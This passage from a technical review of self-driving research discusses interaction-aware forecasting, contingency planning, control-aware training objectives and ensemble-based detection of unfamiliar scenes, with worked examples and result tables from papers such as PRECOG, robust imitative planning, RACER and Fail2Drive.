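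For a model that forecasts step by step, the difference comes down to one factor. Conditioning on the robot car's trajectory *s*ʳ gives the other drivers' trajectories *s*ʰ the probability

$$q(s^h \mid s^r) \propto \prod_t q(s_t^h \mid s_{1:t-1})\; q(s_t^r \mid s_{1:t-1})$$

while intervening, which statisticians write with a "do", gives

$$q(s^h \mid \mathrm{do}(s^r)) = \prod_t q(s_t^h \mid s_{1:t-1})$$

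The extra factor in the first formula gives more weight to futures in which the robot car's movement was natural, and those are the futures in which the other drivers gave way.

Tang and colleagues simulated two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car was travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so the robot car would normally have yielded. Instead it accelerated hard. In the conditional forecast, the human-driven car always yielded and the cars never collided. When the researchers actually ran the manoeuvre, the human-driven car sometimes didn't yield, and when it did, it braked much later than forecast.

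They also examined Trajectron++, a widely used forecaster, on nuScenes. Its forecasts for the first two seconds partly depended on where the robot car would be two to six seconds ahead, which no real driver could know. Giving the model the robot car's future positions improved its likelihood score by 13.4%, but only by 4.8% after the researchers removed this dependence. The flaw therefore improves measured accuracy on recorded data.

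Planning over latent variables answers much of the objection. PRECOG fixes the robot car's latent values and draws the other drivers' from their ordinary distribution, without reweighting them to fit the plan. In ESP, each driver's next move depends only on earlier positions. Fixing the robot car's values this way is an intervention within the model, and Tang and colleagues suggest intervening on a joint model as an alternative to their own design. The nuScenes test still used hindsight, since the goal was based on where the robot car ended up, which may have resulted from what the other drivers did.

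The reactions ESP learns can also misrepresent cause and effect. ESP receives positions and LIDAR, but no indicator lights or hand signals. If drivers tend to creep forward after someone waves them on, it will wrongly learn that creeping forward makes people stop. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that predicting what follows an action isn't enough to establish what would happen if a system imposed that action.

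### Contingencies from Observations

Two years after PRECOG, in *Contingencies from Observations*, Rhinehart and colleagues used such plans to drive a simulated car in CARLA. Their main example is an unprotected left turn, in which the robot car must cross the path of an oncoming car that has priority but may yield. A good driver edges into the junction to show that they intend to turn, then turns if the other car slows and waits if it doesn't.

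A planner that commits to a fixed sequence of positions can't do this. Any sequence that turns promptly will risk a crash if the other driver keeps going, so the best safe one waits outside the junction until the other car has passed. What the driver has is a contingency plan, whose later actions depend on what the other car turns out to do. Its advantage follows from an inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_h\big[\max_a R(a, h)\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}_h\big[R(a, h)\big]$$

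Here *R* is the value of action *a* when the other driver does *h*. Suppose turning is worth 10 if the other driver yields and −100 if not, waiting is worth 4 either way, and the other driver yields half the time. Turning is then worth −45 on average, so the best choice made in advance is to wait, which is worth 4. Choosing after finding out whether the other driver yields is worth 7 on average.

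The latent variables provide such a plan without any change to the model. Even after the software has fixed *z*ʳ, the robot car's next position still depends on where all the cars have been. The latent values therefore act as the settings of a policy, a rule that chooses the next move based on what has happened so far. If every value is zero, for example, the car makes the model's average expert move at each step, which may mean turning if the oncoming car has slowed and waiting if it hasn't.

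This approach can't represent some contingency plans. In a simplified version with discrete choices, each latent value selects the model's most likely response, its second most likely, and so on. The car fixes that selection in advance, so it can't plan to make the most likely response if the other driver yields and the second most likely if not. Rhinehart and colleagues speculate that good plans exist in most scenes despite this limit, and their experiments support this.

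The planner maximises PRECOG's objective with an added penalty for breaking any constraints on how the cars move. The car carries out one step of the plan, then the software plans again. The tests covered the left turn, overtaking on a highway, and a right turn into a lane with another car in it. Each planner drove 30 episodes per scenario, in locations that were not in the training data. An episode counted as a near-expert success if the car arrived as quickly as an expert and had no near-collisions.

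| Planner | Left turn, near-expert (of 30) | Overtaking, near-expert (of 30) | Right turn, near-expert (of 30) | Reached the goal at all (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency planner | 28 | 27 | 27 | 83 |
| Fixed path, ignoring the car's influence on others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Joint plan, as if the other driver will obey it | 9 | 12 | 9 | 82 |
| Imitative model of one car | 16 | 8 | 2 | 55 |
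| MFP, an earlier joint forecaster | 9 | 9 | 9 | 55 |

The fixed-path planner always arrived, but too slowly. The planner that assumed the other driver would yield had near-collisions whenever that driver didn't. The contingency planner was almost always quick and safe, although it failed to arrive seven times.

These results are strong, but they cover a narrow case, with only one other car, which followed a script. The researchers generated the training data with scripts for the same decisions, so the data included the kind of driver used in the test. The experiment shows that contingency planning works when the forecasts of other drivers' reactions are good. The nuScenes results left open whether a model can learn such forecasts from real traffic.

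Rhinehart and others later extended the approach to road users the car can't see yet. *Is Anyone There?* (2023), listed on the *Papers* page of Rhinehart's LEAF Lab at Toronto, describes a planner that prepares for hidden vehicles the car's own movement may reveal.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the car

All these models spend as much effort on a pedestrian walking away behind the car as on one about to step into the road. The 2017 paper had objected to judging components this way, and McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, worked out an alternative for forecasting, with Levine as a co-author. They give each road user *n* a weight

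$$w_n = \max_{k} \big\| \pi(y) - \pi(y \text{ with } y_n \text{ replaced by } \hat{y}_n^k) \big\|_1$$

The controller *π* turns a set of trajectories into steering, throttle and braking. It runs once on the recorded trajectories *y*, then again with one person's trajectory replaced by a sampled forecast *ŷ*, and the weight is the largest change in the controls over ten samples. For the pedestrian behind the car, no plausible trajectory changes anything, so the weight is close to zero. Training then maximises

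$$\sum_n w_n \log q_\theta(y_n \mid x)$$

where *x* is what the road users have done so far. The method only needs to run the controller, so it also works with hand-written controllers that can't pass gradients back to the forecaster.

In the CARLA test, a car drove 200 metres past pedestrians who occasionally crossed the road, and did so more often than in training. An R2P2 forecaster led to 11 collisions in 100 drives with standard training and one with the weights, and the success rate rose from 89% to 99%. The weighted model's average forecast error was slightly worse, at 2.14 metres against 2.09, so choosing by this usual measure of accuracy would have favoured the more dangerous forecaster. The car also drove about 5% slower with the weighted model.

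The improvement over standard training is too large to be luck, but the ranking among the weighted methods is less certain. Weighting by the controller's gradient resulted in four collisions, and a forecaster that sampled from the pedestrians' true programmed behaviour resulted in two. For simplicity, McAllister and colleagues assumed that other people don't anticipate what the car will do, which excludes the reactions that PRECOG was built to capture.

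### Joint forecasting in 2025 and 2026

Many recent joint forecasters predict short pieces of movement the way language models predict words. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) uses a vocabulary of 2,048 pieces, each half a second long. At every step, the network assigns a probability to each piece for each vehicle, draws one piece per vehicle, and uses the results as input for the next step.

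*INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) plans with a model of this kind called SMART. SMART's probabilities factor in the same way as ESP's, with the vehicles' movements within a step independent given everyone's past. The planner generates a few candidate manoeuvres from the map, then runs SMART once for each, replacing the robot car's predicted movement with the planned one at every step. The paper describes this as exact conditioning, but it is an intervention in Tang and colleagues' sense, which is what a planner needs. The planner then refines each candidate, with a penalty for straying so far that the forecast reactions might no longer apply.

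INTERACT achieved the best result yet on the nuPlan benchmark, with its largest gains in interactive scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues also report that until then, the strongest nuPlan planners that reasoned about other vehicles assumed those vehicles would hold a constant velocity. Planners that forecast other drivers' reactions had not driven better as a result. Each INTERACT candidate is a fixed trajectory, so the car adapts to other drivers only by planning again, whereas a latent plan already includes how the car will adapt. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) warns that forecasts conditioned on the car's plan treat the car as a leader that others follow, which can make a planner too aggressive.

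The same kind of model can also generate the traffic in a simulator, and much of Rhinehart's recent work is on this. He co-authored the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (2023), which scores simulated road users on how closely their behaviour matches recordings. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) adds raw LIDAR to the usual input of labelled positions, because a driver may slow down for a blind corner that the labels don't include. One network forecasts which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied, and a diffusion model uses that forecast to generate all the vehicles' movements together.

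AutoWorld scored 0.7865 on the Waymo measure, only slightly higher than the best simulator fine-tuned with rewards (0.7864) and SMART (0.7814). The gap was much larger on nuPlan, where AutoWorld had a collision rate of 8.1% and the next-best simulator had 23.8%.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also tested whether the simulated drivers react to others by letting an outside planner drive one car while AutoWorld controlled the rest. With a rule-based planner, that car's collision rate was 10.5%, compared with 34.5% in Nexus, a recent diffusion-based simulator. AutoWorld's drivers are therefore better than Nexus's at avoiding a car that the simulator doesn't control. It is harder to establish whether they avoid it the way people would, because the recordings show only how people reacted to what the original car did.

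## Unfamiliar scenes: detecting them and planning cautiously

A single imitative model has no measure of epistemic uncertainty, so it can be confidently wrong in an unfamiliar scene. As a made-up example, suppose a network trained on straight roads and right-angled junctions reaches a roundabout. It predicts each next position straight ahead, with a noise scale of 0.02 metres. A trajectory onto the central island matches every prediction, so no trajectory scores higher. A trajectory around the island has to deviate from the predictions, and a single step that ends 0.1 metres to the side is five noise scales away, which lowers log *q* by 5²/2 = 12.5. If the exit is on the far side, the goal likelihood doesn't favour going around the island, because the route across it also reaches the exit.

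### Translating unfamiliar images into familiar ones

McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, wanted a robot's uncertainty to rise only when the unfamiliar part of a camera image affects the risk of a collision. They argued that modeling the images and stopping whenever one looks improbable makes a robot far too cautious. For example, a robot trained under white ceilings may drive well under black ones, but with this method it would stop anyway.

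Their method uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers *z* and reconstructs an image from them. They train it only on familiar images. When the robot sees an unfamiliar image *x**, the software draws several values of *z* and turns each into an image *x*. These reconstructions resemble the training data, because the network has learned to produce nothing else. A second network, with sampled weights *w*, then predicts from each reconstruction whether the planned steering actions *A* will end in a collision *y*:

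$$p(y \mid x^*, A) = \iiint p(y \mid x, A, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, p(x \mid z)\, p(z \mid x^*)\, dw\, dx\, dz$$

If only the floor colour is new, the reconstructions all have the walls and doors in the same places, so the predictions agree. A traffic cone that the robot has never seen may appear as different objects in different reconstructions, so the predictions differ. The robot asks a human to take over when *μ* − *βσ* falls below 2 seconds, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted time to a collision. With a larger *β*, the robot crashes less but drives itself less of the time.

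McAllister and colleagues tested this on recordings from a small remote-controlled car, with one building for training and another for testing. They assumed that a human who takes over always prevents the crash. The share of crashes averted depended on how much of the time the car drove itself:

| Method | 50% autonomous | 80% autonomous | 90% autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable images only | 23.6% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
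| Dropout | 82.0% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| Dropout with translated images | 88.9% | 70.9% | 56.6% |
| Ensemble | 89.6% | 75.3% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble with translated images | 91.4% | 76.6% | 64.0% |

Translation improved dropout by seven points at 50% autonomy, but it improved the ensemble by less than two points and made it slightly worse at 90%. Most of the benefit came from choosing an ensemble, which counts somewhat against the doubts about ensembles that McAllister had co-written a year earlier. The alarm based on improbable images averted fewer crashes than asking for help at random, which would avert roughly half of them if the car asked half the time.

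### Robust imitative planning

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied ensembles to whole driving plans. Filos and Tigas were at Oxford, and their co-authors were McAllister, Rhinehart, Levine and Gal. Their method, robust imitative planning, starts by training *K* imitative models, each with its own random starting weights and its own random resample of the demonstrations. In familiar scenes, the data push all the models towards similar scores. In unfamiliar scenes nothing does, so the scores can differ widely. The variance of the scores serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty about a plan *s*:

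$$u(s) = \mathrm{Var}_k \big[ \log q_k(s \mid \phi) \big]$$

The planner then replaces the single model's score with either the worst score in the ensemble or the average one. The worst-case rule is

$$s^* = \arg\max_s \Big[ \min_k \log q_k(s \mid \phi) + \log p(G \mid s, \phi) \Big]$$

and the averaging rule has the mean over *k* in place of the minimum.

Suppose three models score three plans that reach the goal equally well:

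| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −12 | −10 | −7.7 | −12 | 22.9 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −8 | −4.0 | −8 | 8.0 |
| 3 | −4 | −5 | −4 | −4.3 | −5 | 0.2 |

A planner using only model 1 picks plan 1, which the other two models score as very unlike expert driving. Averaging the three scores picks plan 2. The worst-case rule picks plan 3, which no model scores below −5.

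This rule averages the logarithms of the models' probabilities, while the Bayesian formula in the 2017 paper averages the probabilities themselves. Averaging the probabilities gives about 0.12 for plan 1, 0.09 for plan 2 and 0.01 for plan 3, so plan 1 would win because of one confident model. Averaging the logarithms is more cautious because one model's extremely low probability for a plan can nearly rule it out.

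A plan can have low variance and still be dangerous. If all three models in the example scored plan 1 at −1, the variance would be zero and every rule would choose that plan, however dangerous it was. The variance would also be zero for a plan that every model scored at −30. And because the worst-case rule favours plans that the models score similarly, the alarm may not go off in an unfamiliar scene. In the example, the variance is only 0.2 for the chosen plan, although the models' scores for the other two plans differ widely.

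Filos and colleagues search for the best plan by gradient ascent, as in the single-model planner. They also tried choosing from a fixed library of 64 typical expert trajectories, which was 20 times faster. The library worked as well in familiar scenes but noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones, where the car may need a path that isn't in the library.

The method treats the car's position as exactly known. The 2017 paper called for passing uncertainty about location to the planner too, and position estimates may well be less certain on an unfamiliar road.

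### The CARNOVEL tests

On nuScenes, the worst-case planner's average error in Boston was 3.29 metres, compared with 3.64 for a single imitative model. But Filos and colleagues couldn't control how that benchmark divided its scenes, so they couldn't make the test scenes unfamiliar. They therefore built CARNOVEL, a set of CARLA tasks on kinds of road that the training data lack. The models learned from CARLA's autopilot in Town01, then drove each test route ten times. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without an infraction. The success rates, with the reported standard errors, were:

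| Planner | Abnormal turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single imitative model | 74 ± 11% | 70 ± 11% | 20 ± 9% | 47 ± 15% |
| Ensemble, best score | 69 ± 9% | 75 ± 0% | 6 ± 10% | 51 ± 21% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84 ± 14% | 98 ± 8% | 38 ± 6% | 65 ± 23% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87 ± 14% | 88 ± 13% | 42 ± 6% | 63 ± 5% |

The best-score planner uses the same ensemble but rates each plan by the highest score any model gives it, and on roundabouts it did worse than a single model. The improvement therefore depends on how the planner combines the models' scores, not just on having extra networks.

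The error bars are wide. On abnormal turns, the worst-case rule's 13-point lead is smaller than its own standard error. The evidence is stronger for averaging on hills and for the worst-case rule on roundabouts, where the leads are about twice the combined error. The worst-case planner still failed on more than half of its roundabout runs. In the busy town, a baseline that received the simulator's true state succeeded 65% of the time, the same rate as the averaging rule.

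Infraction rates didn't always improve. On abnormal turns, the averaging rule had 7.9 infractions per kilometre, compared with 5.6 for the single model, though the errors were again large. On roundabouts, the worst-case rule had 4.3, while a camera-based method that succeeded in only 8% of runs had 3.7.

Filos and colleagues also overstate the single model's failure on roundabouts. They write that it and the camera-based method score "almost 0%" there, but they report success rates of 20% and 8%. The worst-case rule roughly doubled the single model's success rate, a smaller improvement than "almost 0%" implies.

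To test whether uncertainty could warn of a crash, the researchers collected 50 scenes per method in which the car crashed, and recorded the uncertainty 4 seconds before each crash. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but the single model's negative log-likelihood couldn't detect the coming crashes. This supports the argument that a single density model can't detect its own failures. However, each method was tested on its own crashes, so the two signals weren't compared on the same scenes.

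A variant, adaptive robust imitative planning, uses an expert's plan when the variance of its own chosen plan exceeds a threshold, then updates the models with that demonstration. Engineers set the threshold on separate validation data to allow a chosen rate of missed detections. On the CARNOVEL tasks where the basic method did worst, success rose with the number of demonstrations.

The expert in these tests was CARLA's autopilot, which is always ready to respond, unlike a person who has stopped paying attention. Filos and colleagues also acknowledge that updating the models during driving can make them lose what they learned earlier and may take many demonstrations. The car calls on the expert only if the alarm goes off, so this variant doesn't help when the models all make the same mistake and fail to trigger it.

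### Whether disagreement is a reliable alarm

A year later, Malinin, Band and colleagues (2021), including Gal, presented a much larger test in *Shifts*. Their dataset includes 600,000 traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving fleet of the technology company Yandex. Forecasting models train on scenes from Moscow in dry weather, and the final shifted test set comes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and includes rain and snow. The baselines are versions of robust imitative planning that forecast other vehicles' movements instead of planning the car's own.

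Malinin and colleagues measured how well each model's uncertainty score separated shifted scenes from familiar ones. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. On the final test set, single imitative models scored 51.8% and ensembles of five scored 50.9%. A simpler type of network scored 52.8% alone and 52.1% in an ensemble. The shift did affect the forecasts, as the error of the best of the imitative ensemble's five trajectories rose from 0.73 metres on familiar scenes to 0.92 metres on shifted ones.

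These poor results don't test the 2020 alarm, because the uncertainty score was the ensemble's average log-likelihood with the sign reversed, not the variance of log *q*. The average mixes the models' disagreement with the ordinary unpredictability of traffic, and Malinin and colleagues suggest that this unpredictability may have obscured the signal. In their weather-forecasting experiments, measures of total uncertainty detected shifted data with a ROC-AUC of about 66%, while measures of disagreement reached 78% to 84%. The variance might therefore have done better on the traffic scenes too.

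The average log-likelihood was also better at finding bad forecasts than at finding new cities. Malinin and colleagues replaced forecasts with the true outcomes, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the remaining error as they went. The ensemble of simpler networks scored 10.6 on a likelihood-based measure of error, compared with about 33 if the forecasts were replaced in random order. For a car, knowing that a forecast is likely to be wrong is arguably more useful than knowing that the city or weather is unfamiliar.

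De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, took a different approach to the same dataset. They freeze a trained forecaster's encoder, which summarises the scene, and add a second output network that predicts the later half of a vehicle's observed path from the earlier half. Because the later half is already known, the software can calculate the prediction error while the car is driving. The alarm score is the size of the error's gradient at the input to the network's last layer, which measures how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to fit what happened. This score reached a ROC-AUC of 71.0%, compared with 51% for the prediction error.

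At a score of 71%, many familiar scenes still look stranger to the method than unfamiliar ones. The method was also less dependable on a second dataset, Argoverse, from which De Vita and colleagues removed certain manoeuvres before training. It scored between 70% and 79%, but results varied between runs, and the unfamiliar manoeuvres often produced smaller gradients than the familiar ones. In those cases, an alarm triggered by large gradients would have flagged the familiar manoeuvres instead. The method worked much better as a crash warning in a simple driving simulator. One second before a collision at an intersection, it separated crashes from safe driving with a score of 96.1%, and it took only 3 to 4 milliseconds to compute.

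A planner can also measure distance to the training data instead of disagreement within an ensemble. Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues (2023), in *Get Back Here*, compared the two on simulated robot arms. Their planner predicts thousands of short futures and picks the one that best returns the arm to states the human demonstrators visited. One version rewards closeness to the nearest demonstrated state, and others penalise ensemble disagreement. After practice in the new conditions, the distance version did best. When the arm's starting position varied most widely, its success rate at lifting a cube was about 50 percentage points higher than that of an ensemble that only imitated the demonstrators.

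This result may not carry over to cars. Each state of the robot arm consisted of 10 to 14 numbers, so distance is a natural way to compare them. Two LIDAR maps or camera images can differ greatly in ways that don't matter to the driver, which is the problem McAllister and colleagues set out to solve in 2018. Cideron and colleagues cite robust imitative planning but didn't test it.

### Cautious learning on a small rally car

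Levine's lab later applied caution under epistemic uncertainty to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast around an outdoor course. Because the car learns in the real world, it inevitably enters unfamiliar situations, and a rollover can damage it.

RACER trains an ensemble of networks called critics. Each critic predicts a probability distribution over the return *Z*, the total future reward after an action, with later rewards counting for less. The software mixes these distributions into one and judges the action by its conditional value at risk, the average return in the worst outcomes:

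$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[ Z \mid Z \le v_\alpha \big]$$

With *α* = 0.9, the threshold *v*ₐ marks off the worst tenth of outcomes.

Suppose four of five critics predict a return of 100 for a fast turn, and the fifth predicts an even chance of 100 or a crash with a return of 0. An equal mixture of their predictions has a 10% chance of a crash, so its mean is 90, but its conditional value at risk, the average over the worst tenth of outcomes, is 0. If all five critics predict 70 for a slower turn, the fast turn has the higher mean and the slow turn has the higher conditional value at risk. Averaging each critic's worst tenth separately would give 80 for the fast turn, which is again higher than 70. Mixing the predictions first therefore gives more weight to a crash that only one critic predicts. The penalty disappears once more driving leads all the critics to predict that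 the turn is safe.

RACER also limits the car's speed. The limit starts low and rises only when raising it improves the conditional value at risk. To discourage jumps to untried speeds, Stachowicz and Levine train the critics to give more spread-out predictions for actions beyond the limit.

On the real car, RACER had two failures during training, neither above 2 metres per second. A standard reinforcement learning method had four, two of them above that speed. RACER also ended up faster, averaging 3.32 metres per second against 2.92. Stachowicz and Levine say RACER reduced failures by more than half, but a drop from four to two is exactly half, and the counts are too small to show much on their own.

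The simulations provide better evidence. Over five training runs on flat ground, RACER averaged 69 rollovers per run, compared with 287 for the standard method, and was again faster. When RACER did not account for epistemic uncertainty, it averaged 122. Most of the reduction therefore came from its other precautions, but accounting for epistemic uncertainty cut the remaining rollovers by over 40%.

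RACER needs a safe way to begin, which for this car means driving slowly. Stachowicz and Levine don't claim that it guarantees safety for full-sized cars. RACER reduces its uncertainty by collecting experience, including crashes, whereas robust imitative planning relies on existing recordings to handle an unfamiliar road, unless an expert intervenes.

### Recent driving models in unfamiliar scenes

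Newer and larger driving models still have trouble with unfamiliar scenes. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven learned models in CARLA on 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or an obstacle of an unfamiliar shape, so the researchers could attribute a drop in performance to that change. On average, the success rate fell by 22.8% of its original value.

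Better inputs and broader training didn't solve the problem. SimLingo, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model, fell from 79% to 55%. PlanT 2.0 fell from 85% to 58% even though it receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so perception failures can't fully explain the drop. In some scenes, trucks or hay bales blocked the entire road. In one of these, another model, TransFuser++, correctly detected a vehicle but still planned to drive at full speed. Stopping and waiting at a blocked road is rare in the training data, so a model can imitate that data well without learning to do it.

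A rule-based driver's score fell only from 97% to 95%, but it had access to the simulator's true state, and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new situations. Its score therefore mainly shows that the routes are solvable. The researchers don't claim that scores would drop by the same amount on real roads.

The worst failures occurred when a wall blocked the road, usually one printed with a picture of a road. The four strongest models went from near-perfect scores to zero, including TransFuser++, whose LIDAR should have registered a solid surface. Several models treated the pictured road as a continuation of the real one. Gerstenecker and colleagues didn't test ensembles, but this kind of mistake would be hard to detect from disagreement among an ensemble's models. If models with different designs and sensors all drive into the same wall, several copies of one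 design, trained on the same data, may well all predict that the way is clear.
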